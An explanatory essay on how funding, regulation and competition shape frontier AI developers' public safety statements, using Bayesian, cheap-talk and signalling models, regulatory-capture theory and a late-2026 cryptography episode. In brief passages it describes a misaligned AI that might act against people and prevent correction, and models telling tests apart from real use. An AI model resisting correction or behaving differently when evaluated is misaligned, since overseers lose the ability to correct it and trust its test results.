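# How investor, regulatory and talent incentives shape what AI developers say about safety

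## What do AI developers say about safety, and to whom?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI. Chinese frontier developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Much of what the public hears about AI's dangers comes from these companies. They run most of the tests for these dangers and employ many of the specialists, and some of their chief executives have warned that AI could end human life. Those executives also have to raise money, deal with governments that may regulate their companies, and compete for researchers. Critics and defenders have argued for years over whether these pressures lead the companies to exaggerate the danger or play it down. Why a company makes a claim is a separate question from whether the claim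 is true.

### The companies and their money

Google and Meta can fund AI research largely from advertising revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such income and must persuade outsiders to fund them. Until late 2026 Anthropic relied on private capital, especially from Google and Amazon, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*. In November it sold shares to the public for the first time, 1.127 billion of them at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Together with a private placement, a separate sale to chosen investors, this raised about $119.5 billion before expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), and implied a company value of about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI was still private in early December and had already cut its target valuation to $1.25 trillion.

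Investors commit sums of that size because of what they expect AI to do, so a forecast of how powerful AI will become is also a forecast about their investment.

Both companies have legal structures meant to keep profit in check. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI.

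### Alignment, existential risk and the trouble with checking

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Developers train a model towards a mathematical target rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts contributed to, points out that this target often captures only part of what developers want. For example, a model may learn to predict the next word of a text when the real aim is an accurate and helpful assistant. Safeguards that developers add afterwards can fail in unfamiliar conditions, such as a request in a language that was rare in the training data.

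Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The argument linking this risk to alignment is that a system far more capable than people, if it pursued the wrong goal, might act against human interests and prevent anyone from correcting it. Estimates of the danger vary enormously. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, puts it at about 80%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for helping to invent the methods behind current AI and now runs an AI company, says he is not worried. These estimates are personal judgements, because the event has never happened and nobody can calculate its probability from past frequencies.

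Outsiders have few ways to test those judgements. Bengio and colleagues report that developers keep private much of what they know about the data they used, the safety problems that arose in training and the results of internal tests. Repeating the work independently would cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a single leading model. The companies also keep systems in-house that are more capable than anything they have released. Even full access would leave what Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap": tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use, and models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Testers who find no problem have therefore not shown that there is none. These obstacles make it equally hard for outsiders to catch a developer that exaggerates the risks and one that understates them.

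Most people rely on other people's accounts of AI safety. A safety narrative is a recurring public account of how dangerous AI is, who can make it safe and what should be done. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on interviews with 57 AI professionals and an analysis of millions of news articles and social media posts. It places such accounts within "framing contests", in which professionals, users and journalists promote their preferred interpretations. Earlier research it cites found four competing narratives in AI news: existential risk; effective accelerationism, the view that faster development is itself good; immediate harms to society; and a balance of risks. Two developers can agree on how dangerous AI is and still promote different narratives because they disagree about whom to trust with the technology.

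### Who hears what

Executives' essays are the most visible kind of statement. They are written for the general public, though journalists and officials also read them closely. An author faces no formal penalty for a prediction that fails. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a 2015 blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a long essay on AI's risks published in January 2026, Amodei wrote, "Humanity needs to wake up." Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes both.

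Model safety reports, often called system cards or model cards, have a narrower readership of researchers, business customers and regulators. A developer publishes one with a new model and describes the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. The reports are technical in tone, but the company usually chooses which tests to run and which results to print. A related document, the frontier safety framework, sets out which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

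Developers address lawmakers through public testimony, such as Altman's to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, and through lobbying papers that argue over the wording of particular bills. They address investors through filings. Because these filings carry legal liability for misleading omissions, a company's lawyers have a reason to list every danger they can think of. Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement it filed before selling shares, warned, for example, of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

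On recruitment pages, companies describe their missions to people who could also work for their rivals. Existing employees get internal messages, which the public sees only if they leak. In one from April 2026, quoted by Platformer, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, presented the danger of AI mainly as a competitor's sales pitch. She told staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction, and the idea that a small group" should control AI, and wrote, "Our positive message will win over time."

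What a developer emphasizes about safety can shift within days, even when the same person is speaking. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, wrote in an essay that he was "deeply afraid" of AI's course (quoted in Lee (2025), *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). He likened AI to "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted by 404 Media). David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom the Trump administration had put in charge of AI policy, attacked the essay on X. Clark then told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing" and that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The essay and the reply are consistent, since a person can fear a technology and still agree with a government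 on much of its policy. But someone who read only the essay would think Anthropic much more alarmed than someone who read only the reply.

### How the dispute over motives began

OpenAI cited safety as a reason to withhold a model years before it released ChatGPT. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, but did not publish the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited concern about "malicious applications", and OpenAI released a version 8% of the size instead. In May, according to MIT Technology Review, the company switched to what it called a "staged release", publishing successively larger versions while selected research institutions studied the full model. It released a version with 774 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

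Researchers split over OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended it, arguing that fake text had never been so easy to produce. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) gave no verdict but set out the case for release, which had received little careful attention. Six months later, OpenAI reported that it had found no malicious use of the versions already available and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, as *How to Share Dangerous AI* records. Neither finding shows whether OpenAI was right to wait. There may have been no misuse because the model was harmless or because the precaution worked. The replications do suggest that withholding the model could only delay access briefly. Later critics repeatedly pointed out that OpenAI had presented an impressive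 product and, in the same announcement, told the public it was too dangerous to release.

The disagreement reached a much wider public in March 2023, when Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many AI researchers signed an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and called for an immediate pause in training more powerful systems. Musk launched xAI a few months later. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it.

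The one-sentence statement changed the argument more than the pause letter did. The letter asked developers to stop, at least for a while. The statement named a danger without committing its signatories to anything, and three of them ran companies that were building the technology. From then on, anyone who followed the subject had to explain why people would warn about their own product.

### Three explanations

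Many critics see developers' warnings about AI as advertising. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that insiders who talk of extinction are telling the world that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment, and that this talk distracts from the harm AI already does. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, also thinks that stories of rogue AI win press coverage and impress investors. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed. The historian Lee Vinsel calls criticism that repeats such claims "criti-hype".

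Others suspect that developers talk about safety to win favourable rules. In his attack on Clark's essay, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry turns regulation to its own benefit and away from the public's. Altman has made a similar charge. When Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to selected business customers in April 2026, he said that "fear-based marketing" was probably the most effective way to justify keeping AI in a few trusted hands, though he granted that some of the safety concerns were legitimate (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). Both critics have interests of their own, since Sacks is an investor who complained that state regulation was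 hurting startups, and Altman sells a competing product.

If AI developers' warnings are meant to advertise to the general public, they are strange advertisements. Airlines learned long ago to keep the word "safety" out of their marketing because it makes people think of crashes, and Fortune (2026) argued that Amodei was making the mistake that airlines avoid. The warnings might still work on investors, who can be impressed by power that frightens everyone else.

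The opposite view is that the warnings are sincere and, if anything, understate what the speakers believe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by 2030 and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He also wrote that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while admitting fear in private. Two Anthropic research leads backed him publicly, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks said senior staff were generally more worried than junior ones.

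Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. This is good evidence that he meant what he said. The same reasoning does not apply to Hubinger and Marks, who still worked there, although it would be odd to invent an admission that the company has no plan for its central problem shortly before a share sale. The claim about softened language is weaker because it rests on private conversations that nobody else can check.

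Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, makes the broadest case that developers' stated fears are sincere. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. He also points to a written record of Amodei debating the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This evidence nearly rules out the idea that companies invented the fear to sell something. It is weaker evidence against the charge that they choose when to voice it, and to whom. Sincere beliefs can also be wrong. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, rejects Coxon's forecast but credits him with showing what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic think.

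Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, writes in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". It helps to sell the technology "intentional or not", and the speaker may fully believe it. Companies with extraordinary valuations need to be selling something extraordinarily powerful, and few things sound more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation.

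Belief and financial interest can favor the same actions, as they do under a theory common in the industry. Fortune (2026) described it as the view that no rival will act as responsibly, so a careful company has the best chance of building very powerful AI safely if it gets there first. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported a similar account from Coxon, who said his former colleagues see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Someone who sincerely holds this theory and someone who only wants to be rich will both raise as much money as possible, hire the best researchers and train the strongest model, so an observer can learn almost nothing about their motives by watching them race. Serazio's view cannot settle the matter either, because it is compatible with nearly anything a company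 might say. Cases where belief and interest favor different actions are more informative, as when Coxon gave up his shares.

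## When does a statement by an interested party carry information?

Few speakers give up shares, as Coxon did, but a warning made without such a sacrifice can also be evidence. It carries information if the speaker would have been less likely to give it had the danger been low. The greater the drop in likelihood, the more a listener should revise their estimate of the danger. Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the amount.

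### How far a warning should move a listener

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. The developer has tested the system privately. When the developer judges the danger high, it warns the public 90% of the time. When it judges the danger low, it still warns 60% of the time, because warnings win press coverage and impress investors. Assume for now that the developer's private judgement is always right.

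Out of 1,000 such systems, 300 are dangerous, and developers warn about 270 of them. The other 700 are safe, and developers warn about 420 of those. So 270 of the 690 warnings concern a dangerous system, and a listener who hears one should move from 30% to about 39%:

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

If the developer warns only 10% of the time when it judges the danger low, there are 70 needless warnings instead of 420, and 270 of the 340 warnings concern a dangerous system. A listener who hears a warning should then put the probability of danger at about 79%. The warning may be worded identically in both cases, but it is stronger evidence here because the developer is less likely to issue it about a safe system.

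Nobody outside a company knows that figure, and much of the disagreement over developers' motives is about it. Critics who see the warnings as advertising think developers would issue them almost regardless of the facts, while defenders think a developer with a safe product would usually call it safe.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that developers judge their own systems correctly. If the developer that rarely warns needlessly is just as honest but right about its own system only 80% of the time, its warning should move the listener's estimate to about 55%, not 79%.

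### Cheap talk

These examples took the frequency of warnings as given. Economists try to explain it with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They call a statement cheap talk when making it carries no direct penalty for the speaker and the listener cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission*, where a sender knows something that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

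Suppose danger ranges from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely beforehand. The public wants its level of caution to match the danger. The developer knows the true value but always wants 10 points more caution, perhaps because caution burdens its smaller rivals. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. The developer cannot credibly report the exact number, because if the public believed exact reports, a developer that found 50 would report 60. The public, knowing this, would subtract 10, and the developer would then do better by adding 20.

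A vague report can still be credible. Suppose the developer says only whether the danger is "low", meaning below 30, or "high", meaning above it. The public responds with the middle of the range it hears, 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". A developer that finds exactly 30 would like a response of 40, halfway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either word. If it finds less than 30, it does better by saying "low", and if it finds more, it does better by saying "high". It therefore has no reason to lie, though the public learns much less than the developer knows.

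Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender in their model always, in effect, reveals only which band the truth falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in part of the proof and supplied a correct one, so the theorem stands. The closer the two sides' interests, the more the receiver can learn. A developer that wanted 1 extra point of caution could use up to seven bands, while one that wanted 25 or more extra points could convey nothing.

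The direction of the bias matters as much as its size. A developer that wants 10 points less caution than the danger deserves, say because it is about to sell shares, would say "low" for any danger from 0 to 70 and "high" only above that. The public therefore learns little from its "low" and more from its "high". A statement carries more information when it goes against the speaker's bias, whether it is a warning from someone who would rather have kept people calm or a reassurance from someone who would rather have alarmed them.

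Frontier developers address several audiences at once, so it is hard to tell whether they are biased towards reassurance or alarm. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to persuade Wall Street that their businesses were sound and growing fast while assuring governments that their models posed no unacceptable risk. Both aims favour reassurance, but critics who call the warnings a sales pitch think alarm is better for business. Listeners who disagree about the bias will draw different conclusions from the same statement, even though each reasons correctly from their own assumptions.

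MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* show that, in this model, a sender who wants exactly what the receiver wants can reveal everything, while two parties in pure conflict end up with "babbling", messages that the receiver may as well ignore. Most real conversations fall between these extremes. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in an article also called *Cheap Talk*, rejected both the idea that ordinary talk generally leads to efficient results and the idea that it is never credible. A developer's warning to hospitals that its AI system makes mistakes about drug doses is plausibly credible cheap talk, since neither side wants a patient to die. When the same developer tells legislators which companies a safety law should cover, their interests differ much more.

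### Costly signals

Some acts are believable because an insincere person would not benefit from them. Economists call these costly signals. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) develops the idea using education. Employers cannot directly observe an applicant's ability, but if able people find it easier to earn a degree, the degree can identify them even if they learned nothing useful. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems* explains that a signal is informative only if the net benefit of sending it differs between types of sender, so expense alone is not enough.

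Suppose that delaying a model for more safety tests costs a developer $500 million in lost sales, and that being believed about safety is worth $300 million in customers and goodwill. An insincere developer would lose $200 million by delaying, so it releases the model at once. A sincere developer thinks the model could do serious harm and values preventing it at $400 million, because it cares about the victims or expects to have to compensate them. Delaying is therefore worth $700 million to it, $200 million more than the delay costs. Only the sincere developer delays, so the public can tell the two apart.

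A delay distinguishes the sincere developer from the insincere one if it costs between $300 million and $700 million. The insincere developer would copy a cheaper delay, and even the sincere one could not justify a more expensive one.

It also fails when a reputation for safety becomes more valuable. If being believed is worth $600 million, the insincere developer nets $100 million by delaying, so both developers delay and the public can't tell which is sincere. Six hundred million dollars is a small sum for a company worth about $1.5 trillion, the value implied by Anthropic's share sale. If a reputation for caution raised such a company's value by a tenth of one percent, it would be worth $1.5 billion, three times the cost of the delay. A costly act of caution is therefore weaker evidence of a developer's sincerity when investors reward caution more.

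Outsiders also have to estimate how much the developer gave up by acting. A developer that was short of computing power might have had to postpone its release anyway, in which case it gave up nothing by delaying. Even a perfect signal of sincerity shows only that the developer believes in the danger, and the developer may have misread its own tests.

### Disclosure and silence

A developer sometimes holds evidence that others can check, such as a test result from an outside laboratory. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each modelled this situation in 1981, with speakers who can withhold information but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places such disclosure at one end of a continuum and cheap talk, in which people can lie freely, at the other. The risks a company lists in its S-1 fall somewhere in the middle, because the company can be held legally liable for what it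 says there.

When disclosure is possible and free, silence can be very informative. Suppose an outside laboratory scores five developers' models for safety, and the scores are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each developer can publish its score or withhold it, but can't change it. The public knows the scores but not which developer got which. If all five stayed silent, the public would assume each had the average score, 60, so the developers with 80 and 100 would do better to publish. The average among the remaining three is 40, so the developer with 60 publishes too. That lowers the average to 30, so the developer with 40 publishes. Only the developer with 20 stays silent, and the public can infer its score.

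Economists call this unravelling, and it depends on the public knowing that a score exists. Suppose instead that each developer has a 50% chance of having no score, perhaps because it never took the test. The public then rates a silent developer at about 51, because it may have no score to publish. Developers with scores of 20 and 40 can now get a higher rating by staying silent. In this model, a rule that made every developer take the test, and made it public that they had, would expose the bad results even if nobody had to publish a score. Without such a rule, a developer may do better not to take the test.

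Evidence also varies in how easily others can check it. In July 2026 Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a faster attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data with a shared key. It described both in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on a blog about cryptography, pointed out that anyone can run the HAWK attack code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is harder to check. A computer can check a formal proof, but human experts often still have to decide whether the theorem it proves is the one that matters. Some published claims can therefore be checked by anybody, and others by only a few dozen specialists.

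### Strategy, motivated reasoning and selection

In the models, a developer is a single actor that knows what it believes and chooses its words to suit its interests. Sometimes that is accurate. An executive may suspect that a claim is exaggerated, or that a reassurance leaves out something important, and make it anyway because doing so is advantageous. Most critics seem to have this deliberate strategy in mind when they call a warning marketing.

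But a financial interest can also change what a person believes. People tend to look for flaws in evidence they dislike and accept evidence they like without much inspection, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Executives can therefore sincerely believe statements that serve their interests. One whose company needs another $10 billion may come to believe that only a careful company can be trusted with powerful AI, and that hers is one. Another may decide that the dangers are remote because taking them seriously would mean stopping.

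Selection can make a view common at a company without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 AI researchers believe both that AI is extremely dangerous and that careful people should build it first. If 20% of them start or join a frontier developer, compared with 2% of the other 900, the company ends up with 20 believers and 18 others, so a view held by a tenth of researchers is the majority view there. Investors can add to this selection by funding the founders with the boldest forecasts, and boards can do so by promoting leaders who want to keep going. The same process could fill another company with people who were never worried about AI.

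People can make the same statement for different reasons, and a transcript would not show which reason applied. Suppose three chief executives each tell legislators that AI could be catastrophic and that responsible companies need to stay ahead. One wants a rule that hurts her competitors. Another talked himself into the view while raising money. The third has believed it since she was a student and started her company because of it.

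Other kinds of evidence might distinguish strategy, motivated reasoning and selection. If people are speaking strategically, what they say in public should differ from what they say in private, as Coxon alleged, which is why leaked messages are so useful. Motivated reasoning should shift people's beliefs as their interests change, so their public and private statements should still match. Selection should produce people who held their views before they had money at stake. The record of Amodei debating AI's dangers in 2013 fits selection well, though it does not rule out the other two.

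The distinction changes how much a listener should learn from a warning. Strategy makes needless warnings more common, which is why the listener's estimate fell from 79% to 39%. Motivated reasoning makes the developer's private judgement less reliable, as in the example where 79% fell to 55%. Selection makes agreement among developers weaker evidence. Suppose three developers all give warnings, and each is the kind that warns about safe systems 60% of the time. If their warnings are independent, the listener should go from 30% to about 59%. If their leaders run these companies because they share a belief, the second and third warnings add much less, and the listener's estimate should perhaps be close to the 39% that a single warning justifies.

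Penalties for false statements deter people from saying what they know is false, but they do little about sincere mistakes. Independent testing has a better chance of catching those.

### Why a motive does not refute a claim

Rejecting a claim as false because of its source is known as the genetic fallacy. Suppose a developer would warn of danger 90% of the time whatever it found. Its warning is then no evidence either way, and a listener who thought there was a 30% chance that the danger was high should still think so. Many people who decide that a warning is "just marketing" go further and conclude that there is nothing to worry about, which moves their estimate from 30% towards zero. Lowering the estimate would be justified only if the developer were *more* likely to warn when the danger is low than when it is high.

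It is still reasonable to ask about motives when the only evidence is the speaker's word. A buyer is right to discount a car dealer's assurance that the engine is sound, but can ignore the dealer's motives once an independent mechanic has inspected it. Sacks's investments and Altman's rivalry with Anthropic are likewise reasons to want more than their word for the charges they made, but they do not make those charges false. A company's interest in a calm market does not make its reassurances false either.

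### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A series of announcements about encryption in late 2026 tested these ideas. At first, nobody could check what was being said. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* described vague social media posts by employees and claims from researchers who said they had seen the findings. Rumours spread that AI was close to breaking encryption altogether.

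On 30 November Anthropic published papers on a theoretical attack against lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new "post-quantum" standards designed to withstand future quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic had shown the results to outside cryptographers beforehand and said they had no practical consequences for today's security. Experts could read the papers and judge for themselves, and they found the result real but theoretical, according to Constantin (2026) in *Kobeissi says Anthropic's cryptography result is 'very significant'*. The next day Walsh (2026), in *Anthropic's AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn't break anything*, called the companies' hints nefarious and the published result a joke. He was right that the papers broke no encryption in use.

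A separate finding, however, was unpublished. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US government offices announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography "currently in use" but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and was unrelated to Anthropic's papers. He would not identify the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

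The companies gave their own account two days later, in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) posted on 5 December. They said that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They also said that they had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose, and that they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

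On its own, a claim to have found a secret flaw by secret methods carries little information, and it flatters the companies that make it. Whitehouse's confirmation makes it more credible, because his agency has no stake in either company's valuation and would have embarrassed itself before its American partner and the world's cryptographers by vouching for a flaw that did not exist. But his confirmation is not a wholly separate check. Whitehouse said his agency had learned of the discovery from that partner through classified channels, so his judgement may rest partly on American work. He also had his own use for the news, citing it as proof that Britain's deadlines for adopting the new standards "aren't optional". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the US government were coordinating what they said by 5 December, so their agreement that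 day is weaker evidence than Whitehouse's remarks two days before.

The companies also said they would move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had expected. This plan is only modest evidence for their statement. The work is expensive, but the NSA was urging owners of sensitive systems to hurry anyway, and the move would better protect even a company that had discovered nothing.

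Their silence about methods is harder to interpret than silence about a safety score. In the example of the five developers, only the one with the worst result had a reason to hide it. Here, a company that had found a devastating flaw would have the strongest reason for secrecy, because the details would help attackers, but a company with a modest flaw might also keep quiet and let people imagine something bigger. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected outsiders' guesses. One cryptographer inferred from the list of algorithms in the NSA's guidance that the target might be a widely used type of elliptic-curve encryption, while a former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the announcements. Soghoian believed that those who did know were sworn to secrecy. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate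 threat'*, noted that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the flaws merely weakened the algorithms or broke them.

Whitehouse vouched for the discovery without saying who made it. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves said, in a joint statement, that the US announcement of 2 December referred to their findings. Their claim is very probably true, because the NSA knew who had reported the flaws and the White House shared the statement on X, which it is unlikely to have done if the claim were false. But the public still has only the companies' word for how much of the work their models did and how much their researchers did, and both companies have an interest in crediting the models, which they sell.

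## What do theories of regulation and of technological promises predict?

The cheap-talk model takes a speaker's bias as given. Economists and sociologists have studied where such biases come from, but they looked at truckers, cigarette makers and nuclear planners rather than AI companies. Their theories make quite different predictions about what a frontier AI developer will say.

### Regulation as something an industry acquires

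In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation. He wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. As ProMarket (2021) explains, he drew on Mancur Olson's work on collective action, which holds that a small group of producers organises more easily than a mass of consumers. Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 10 million customers to five companies. Each customer loses $10, which is hardly enough to justify writing to a legislator, while each company gains $20 million and can afford lobbyists.

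Stigler's evidence came from trucking and occupational licensing. He found that American states in the 1930s set looser weight limits for trucks where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways mostly carried goods long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. He expected any industry with enough political power to try to control who could enter its market.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though it is now the usual name for his idea. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket argues that he claimed too much. He knew of rules that plainly hurt an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but he called them exceptions and said that the same theory could explain them. A theory that explains both favours and burdens predicts little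 until someone specifies which groups are best organised.

If the leading AI developers are the best organised, we would expect them to tell officials that the danger lies in very capable models and that government should license or test such models before release. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but all the revenue of a startup that earns $20 million. A rule that exempts small companies would not put them at this disadvantage, at least at first. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) notes that the frontier moves quickly, so a threshold fixed today will eventually cover smaller companies that may be unable to comply.

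Thomas Metcalf applied the theory to AI in "AI Safety and Regulatory Capture" (2025). According to the abstract, as reproduced on Longterm Wiki, researchers, politicians and the public all support safety rules for AI, but powerful organisations can use such rules to enrich themselves unjustly, and AI safety has "enormous potential" for this. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites Metcalf for three features that make the industry vulnerable to capture: rapid innovation, concentrated resources and a large gap between what companies and regulators know.

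That gap in knowledge matters most, because a regulator who cannot tell which test would catch a dangerous model has to ask the companies that build such models. They will probably recommend the tests they already run, and Dickinson observes that dominant companies often present their own habits as "best practices" that poorer competitors struggle to follow. This can happen without anyone lying or taking a bribe. Metcalf describes the harms that captured safety rules could do and criticises several proposed remedies, but he asks for caution rather than for no rules. His argument is about how easily capture could happen, so it cannot show that any particular company is attempting it.

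### Do technology companies ask for barriers?

Ball accepts that regulated companies often shape the rules that govern them. But he thinks critics misjudge the technology industry, which he says has in recent decades been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition". He argues that large technology companies have preferred to exploit existing rules, and cites Lina Khan's account of how Amazon grew by finding ways around antitrust law. He worries at least as much that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies might use a central AI regulator to protect their own work, for example by having it require a licensed professional to review AI output.

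*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) makes the opposite claim, that large technology firms are "widely known to lobby for strategic regulation". Its main example is only partly convincing. Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to put obligations on companies that build products with general-purpose models rather than on the companies that make the models. This would shift the burden to other companies, but it would also help new rivals that wanted to make their own models.

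Dickinson's example is California's privacy law of 2018. Legislators passed it hurriedly, using some wording from lobbyists, to prevent a stricter ballot initiative funded by a wealthy property developer. The largest companies could best absorb the cost of complying, but they had not asked for the law. They tried to weaken a law they expected to get anyway, which is compatible with Ball's claim.

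A footnote in Dickinson's article is harder to reconcile with Ball's argument. In March 2025 OpenAI wrote to the White House's science and technology office, described the Chinese developer DeepSeek as "state-controlled" and recommended that the government ban its models. OpenAI may have had real security concerns, but banning a competitor's product is also a very direct barrier to competition.

Ball's history may also be a poor guide to AI developers. A social network doesn't need a licensing requirement to keep rivals out, because its users stay where their friends are, but AI developers have weaker protection. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours private governance of AI, points to research in which five or six companies have traded the technical lead, with another ten close behind, and estimates that prices adjusted for quality have fallen by about 80% since 2023. Companies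 under that much pressure have more reason to want legal protection than Google had in its early years. Ball's objection should therefore only slightly lower confidence that AI developers seek barriers. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) and *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) investigate empirically how far they have shaped policy.

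### Bootleggers and Baptists

An industry that openly asks for protection looks greedy. In 1983 Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, explained how an industry can get protection without openly asking for it. His example, which the Independent Institute recounts, was the laws that restricted alcohol in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the laws shut down their legal competitors. Without the two groups ever having to meet, legislators could cite the Baptists' reasons while giving the bootleggers what they wanted.

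The coalition is much older than Prohibition. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle mentions London weavers who got a rule about cloth into the Magna Carta. In a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025) reprints, he says that a well-designed regulation can restrict competition while giving citizens "the impression that the only goal is to serve the public interest". He later called his theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

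Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulation to AI in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". In his account, the Baptists sincerely believed that AI would bring disaster without new restrictions, while the bootleggers were chief executives who stood to profit if government approved a few AI vendors and protected them from startups and open-source competitors. He added that people who receive a salary or grants for spreading alarm about AI are probably bootleggers too.

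By that test, Andreessen is also a bootlegger, since his firm invests in the startups that such rules would burden. Yandle's theory also applies to the campaign against AI regulation, which has Baptists who sincerely think that faster progress saves lives and investors who profit if the campaign succeeds. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses that term for the tactic of alleging "regulatory capture" to defeat regulation.

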